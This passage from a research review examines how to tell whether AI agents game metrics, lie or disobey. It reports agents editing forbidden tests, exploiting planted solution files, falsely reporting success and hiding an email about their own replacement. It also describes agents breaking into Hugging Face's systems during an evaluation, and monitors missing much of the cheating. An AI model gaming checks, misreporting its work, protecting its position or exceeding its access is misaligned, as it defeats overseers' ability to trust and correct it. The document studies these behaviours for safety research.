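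Requiring an admission from the model would also distort comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the method in 41 of its 118 flagged runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1 of 95. The judges flagged the two models at much closer rates (69% and 55% of runs), so the gap in admissions may reflect how each model writes more than what it was trying to do.

An agent's written comments also depend on the prompt. Prasad and colleagues compared matched runs in which the agent submitted a program that relied on the shortcut, both with and without the rule against shortcuts. With the rule, the share of runs in which the agent questioned the method rose from 10% to 27%, and the share in which it presented the method as a success fell from 56% to 37%. An annotator who relied on the comments would see a change in attitude even though the agent used the shortcut in both cases.

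Asking the agent afterwards has similar limits. Smith and colleagues checked false claims against the documents in each scenario, then asked the agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false, to separate lies from mistakes. This works only if an agent that has just lied will admit it. Even an agent that admits misconduct may repeat it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real coding transcripts, describes agents that cheat, apologise when caught and then cheat again.

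The record of tool calls is often better evidence than the agent's account. Fu and colleagues modified one repair task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. The agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault, and in 11 of 17 runs it wrongly reported success, much as the tester in the prime-number team announced that all tests pass.

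In this case, annotators can mostly tell from the tool output whether the agents were lying or overconfident. Every false report followed a trial write to the database that had succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. Because the agents had run a check and it had passed, Fu and colleagues call the reports overconfident rather than lies. Annotators can't rule out from the log that an agent stopped after one quick check to finish sooner. Overconfidence would have been a much weaker explanation if an agent had reported success after a failed check or no check at all.

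### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Any annotator would agree that the agents exceeded their limits, but it is less clear why they did so.

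*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on an evaluation. In a brief independent investigation published in August 2026, METR concluded that the attack seemed to be motivated primarily by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The words "seemed" and "primarily" allow for other motives among so many agents.

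The two readings can both be true, since learning how a scorer works is a natural first step towards gaming it. It can also be an attempt to find out what the task requires. Fu and colleagues report a smaller case where an early version of one of their tasks left out the criteria for a valid submission, and an agent attacked the component that graded its work. The agent may have been looking for the missing criteria or for a way to pass without doing the repair.

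How the agents used the information would be better evidence than their search for it. An agent that learns what the scorer checks and then does the task properly was probably trying to understand its instructions. If it produces only what the scorer checks, it is gaming the metric, regardless of why it started looking.

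## Which experiments can identify the cause without relying on a reader's judgement?

Readers of a finished run's trace must infer why the agent acted as it did. Researchers can avoid much of that inference by designing the task so that only some causes could produce the behaviour they count. They can plant an exploit and log its use, change what the agent gains from misbehaving, put pressure on its assigned objective, or insert a known fault.

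### Planting an exploit

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents text games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, along with a simulated file system containing planted exploits. In single-player games, the exploits are a file with the solution and a bug in the game's source code. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's private instructions or write text that appears in the opponent's input. Ordinary software records each use of an exploit, so nobody has to find it in the trace.

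Across twelve models, agents used the planted bugs in 34.8% of runs, the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, the solution file in 12.7% and the means of altering the opponent's input in 3.8%. How often a model used one exploit did not reliably predict how often it used another. For example, o3 opened the solution file in 29.1% of runs but never touched the opponent's files. Each model had only five runs per game, so small differences between models mean little.

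The log proves that an agent opened a file, but not that it knew the file was off limits. In the prompts, Roth and colleagues told agents that they had access to the user's files and didn't forbid reading any of them. They left the limits vague on purpose, because real instructions rarely list everything an agent may not do. Some exploits also didn't help the agent win, so using them doesn't count as gaming under a definition that requires a high score.

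A low rate doesn't prove restraint either. In a separate Wordle test, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always opened the solution file when the prompt gave its location and never did when they had to find it themselves.

### Does repetition show intent?

Roth and colleagues argue that the exploits are mostly deliberate, partly because agents repeat them. They had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the solution file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

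This makes chance an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out a misunderstanding, because an agent that thinks the file is a legitimate resource would also keep opening it. The agent might also be copying its own earlier moves, as the goal-drift experiments suggest agents do. A better test would be to tell the agent halfway through that the file is off limits. An agent that had misunderstood the rules should then stop.

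The agents' written reasoning is stronger evidence. In Tower of Hanoi, o3 wrote "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily", so it is unlikely to have misunderstood the rules. A trace from Gemini 3.1 Pro is more ambiguous. The model refused to use a bug in Wordle because doing so would break the game's rules, then started looking for where the game stored the secret word. It may have thought the rules covered its guesses but not the files. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how many runs contain such statements. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weaker model may trigger a bug by accident.

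The prompt experiments help rule out misunderstanding. An explicit ban on hacks and unintended behaviour lowered the rate of exploits for all five models tested, but some remained. The remaining exploits are the most convincing cases of disobedience, because the agent could no longer assume it had permission. Threatening to replace an agent that lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini used exploits less often under pressure. That is surprising if the agents were exploiting the games to win, though they may not have believed the threat.

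### Tests that an honest program can't pass

The altered tests of Zhong and colleagues address the question of permission more directly, since the instructions give the description priority. A language model altered the tests for 349 software repairs and 103 programming problems in two ways. One version changes a single expected answer, as in the faulty test for 7. The other keeps the correct test and adds a second that contradicts it. For the repairs, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the original solution could still pass.

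GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. The lower figure is better evidence of gaming because no reading of the description allows a function to give two different answers to the same question. When only one answer is changed, an agent might honestly think the change clarifies a vague description.

Even a pass on contradictory tests doesn't establish a motive. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got more than 79% of their passes on these repairs by editing the tests, which the prompt prohibited. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a false test and left a comment explaining why it was false. The edit disobeyed the prompt and raised the score, but the agent may have thought it was fixing a mistake. GPT-5's solution to another task, an object that compares as equal to any piece of text, is much harder to explain as a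 good-faith fix.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stopping meant giving up the chance to pass, so an agent whose overriding goal was to pass would not have stopped. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating may therefore have come from pressure to submit something. Offering help also implied that the task might contain errors, which could have had a separate effect.

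Agents used more exploits on harder games in the benchmark by Roth and colleagues, but cheated more on easier repairs in the one by Zhong and colleagues. Incentives may explain this apparent conflict. An honest win is less likely in a harder game, while the solution file stays just as easy to open. On an altered repair task, an honest pass is impossible at any difficulty, and a more complex program makes cheating harder.

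The altered tests identify which runs broke the rules, so they can be used to measure how much a reader would miss. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, acting as monitors, detected only 42–65% of the cheating on the repair tasks.

### Changing what the agent gains

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested one agent at a time in eight settings.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Omitting the rating link more often for a hostile customer than for a friendly one |
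| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends replacing the assistant more often than one that recommends replacing a Slack assistant |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including a wrong one |
| Hard coding problems | Passing every test, including a wrong one |
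| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice with a rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that the prompt links to a high reward |

The first two settings compare an agent's behaviour under different incentives. If the customer-service agent omits the link for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming score is the difference, 20%. An agent that just forgets the link should forget it equally often with both groups, so the subtraction removes forgetting from the score.

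However, the hostile customer changes more than the likely rating. The software stops each conversation after ten messages from the agent, and an argument may reach that limit before the agent says goodbye and shares the link. The agent may also think that an angry customer doesn't want a survey. A cleaner comparison would use the hostile customer in every run and tell the agent in half of them that nobody reads the ratings. The scoring is also slightly biased because it counts a negative difference as zero, so random variation can raise a model's average but can't lower it below zero.

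The two emails in the second setting are more closely matched, but an assistant that hides news of its replacement may be protecting its position rather than a rating. That would still be self-serving, but not necessarily metric gaming.

Every frontier model gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

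Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers. The gaming rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier value. On average, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This suggests that training can make gaming more common, although some of the increase probably comes from greater ability, because some models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat before the training. In the pair with the smallest increase, the first model had already learned from examples of reasoning, and its later training also included another method.

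Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed more overall at high reasoning than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and each model gamed less at high reasoning in at least one setting.

The researchers then tried two remedies. In the three settings with impossible tasks, they gave the model a permitted way to skip the task or stop. This sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI and xAI models but left it unchanged or slightly higher in the others. The second remedy, an explicit ban on the relevant exploit, reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. The ban nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but had much less effect on coding. Developers can write such a ban only for exploits they already know about.

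The near-zero rate under the ban may simply show that the original instructions were unclear, at least for some of the invalid sales. The original prompt made the quota the agent's "top priority" and only told it to "avoid" large discounts and a product about to be discontinued, so an agent that recorded such a sale could reasonably have believed it was following the prompt.

### Putting pressure on an assigned objective

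In the stock-trading experiments of Arike and colleagues, the researchers chose the agent's objective, so a reader doesn't have to guess what it was. They tested both a profit goal and an emissions goal to check whether the models simply preferred one. Drift scores run from 0, which means no more departure from the goal than in a run without pressure, to a maximum of 1. With a plainly worded goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the agent had to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it had to minimise emissions. Agents drifted from both goals, so a fixed preference can't fully explain the results.

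The comparison shows that pressure changed what the agents bought, but a high score doesn't prove that an agent adopted a new objective. In one follow-up, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. An agent that continued the random strings would fail to use its trading tools and receive the maximum drift score, even with no new objective. The models that had drifted most in the original test also tended to do worse in this follow-up, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

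The agents' stated goals give some further evidence. After runs that combined pressure with a temporary change of goal, GPT-4o mini usually described a goal close to the competing one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. A language model classified these statements, so this part of the experiment relies on a reader's judgement.

Menon and colleagues tested another explanation for drift, that agents give a recent message priority over the system prompt. They put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message, with no other pressure. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so the next most often. Yet Qwen was among the models that drifted after taking over a run from GPT-4o mini. Following the system prompt in this test therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will resist drift.

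Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover experiment in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients above uninsured ones despite pressure to rank them by medical need. Nearly all the models recovered the assigned goal, with Qwen the main exception. They think the results most likely differ from those in the trading task because trading offers more tools and possible actions. If they are right, some of the apparent drift in trading may be difficulty carrying out the right plan. The simulations' different lengths or the models' own values could also explain the difference.

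A takeover only loosely resembles a handover in a team. The new model continues a transcript and may treat the earlier moves as its own, whereas a programmer agent receives messages from a colleague whose advice it can reject.

### Inserting a known fault

Fault injection is the only one of these methods that researchers have applied to cooperating teams. In *Aegis* (2025), Kong, Zhang and colleagues started with successful runs from six multi-agent frameworks. They then used a language model to alter either what a chosen agent read or what it wrote, aiming to produce one or more of MAST's fourteen failure modes. They kept only the altered runs that failed, which gave them 9,533 runs with a known faulty agent and an assigned label. *AgenTracer* (2025) also injects faults into successful runs, and it corrects steps in failed runs to find the decisive error.

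The original run succeeded and the altered one failed, so the researchers have good reason to blame their change. The label is a little less certain, because the check confirms only that the run failed, not that it failed in the planned way. If the researchers pushed an agent to overstep its role, it might also drop a constraint, and the label would cover only the role violation.

The method can't show an agent's motive for disobeying. If researchers replace the tester's honest report with "all tests pass", they know that the trace contains a false report and which agent appears to have sent it, but the tester didn't write the message and had no reason for it. If they instead add an order to skip the tests to the tester's input, the tester is obeying an injected instruction. In neither case did an agent forget its job or try to win the planner's approval. A classifier trained on such runs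 may become good at recognising skipped tests, but it can't learn from them why an agent skipped the tests.

Researchers could plant an incentive instead of a fault, for example by telling half of the testers that their score depends on how many programs they approve. The prompt would not tell the testers whether to lie. This design is closer to the experiments by Smith and colleagues, who found that agents don't always act on a motive given in their prompt, so the researchers would still have to compare the two halves.

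### A proposed test for the prime-number team

The other designs used one agent at a time, except for the two-player games, in which agents played against each other. The following proposal, which has not been tried, combines these designs' methods and applies them to a team of agents.

The experiment counts forbidden imports in the programmer's finished function, which software can detect by recording which libraries the function loads. One of the tests has a time limit that a fast numerical library can meet but plain Python can't. The user never asked for speed, so an honest programmer would fail this test and say so.

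The researchers first run the team with the timed test counting towards the score. They then make four changes, one at a time:

- The test stays and reports its result as before, but the prompt says that it earns no points.
- The researchers remove the test.
- The planner repeats the ban on imports just before the programmer's final draft.
- A more capable model takes over as programmer.

| Cause of the import | Test earns no points | Test removed | Ban repeated | More capable programmer |
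|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner never passed on the ban | Stays | Stays | Stops | Stays |
| The programmer lacks the skill to avoid the library | Stays | Stays | Stays | Mostly stops |
| The programmer has drifted towards speed | Stays | Stays | Often falls | Often falls |
| The programmer is gaming the score | Stops | Stops | May fall | Stays or rises |
| The programmer learned in training to make every test pass | Stays | Stops | May fall | Stays |
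| The programmer obeys a comment in a project file | Stays | Stays | Depends on which text it ranks higher | Uncertain |

The first two changes distinguish an agent that acts to raise its score from one that tries to pass any test it sees. They also separate the effect of changing the score from the effect of changing the programmer's information, because it gets the same test results whether or not the test counts toward the score.

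Some rows need extra checks. The researchers would check the message log to see whether the planner passed on the ban. They would test for drift by repeating the run without the tester's remarks about speed, and for an injected instruction by deleting the comment.

About 40 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in imports from 60% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take more than 400 runs of each version. The test is practical for common failures but needs many more runs for rare ones such as role disobedience.

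The proposal has several weak points. The more capable model will also have been trained differently, so a change in behaviour may not be due to ability alone. An agent may not believe that the timed test earns no points, or may suspect that it is in an experiment and behave unusually well.

A more basic problem is that the test estimates how much each cause contributes across many runs and can't diagnose a single trace. Suppose the share of runs that import the banned library falls from 60% to 30% when the timed test stops earning points. About half of the original imports depended on the score, but the researchers can't tell which ones. A single run may also have two causes, such as a programmer agent that half remembers the ban and has little reason to check it because using the library raises its score.

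Agents in the same team may also have different aims. If the planner aims to earn the points, it might leave the ban out of its instructions so that an honest programmer uses the fast library. The imports would stop once the test earned no points, and anyone using the table would wrongly blame the programmer. Researchers could tell only one agent at a time that the test earns no points, but that agent might tell the others. Replaying the other agents' recorded messages would prevent this, but the agents could then not respond to one another, and the experiment would exclude any aim that emerges from their exchange.
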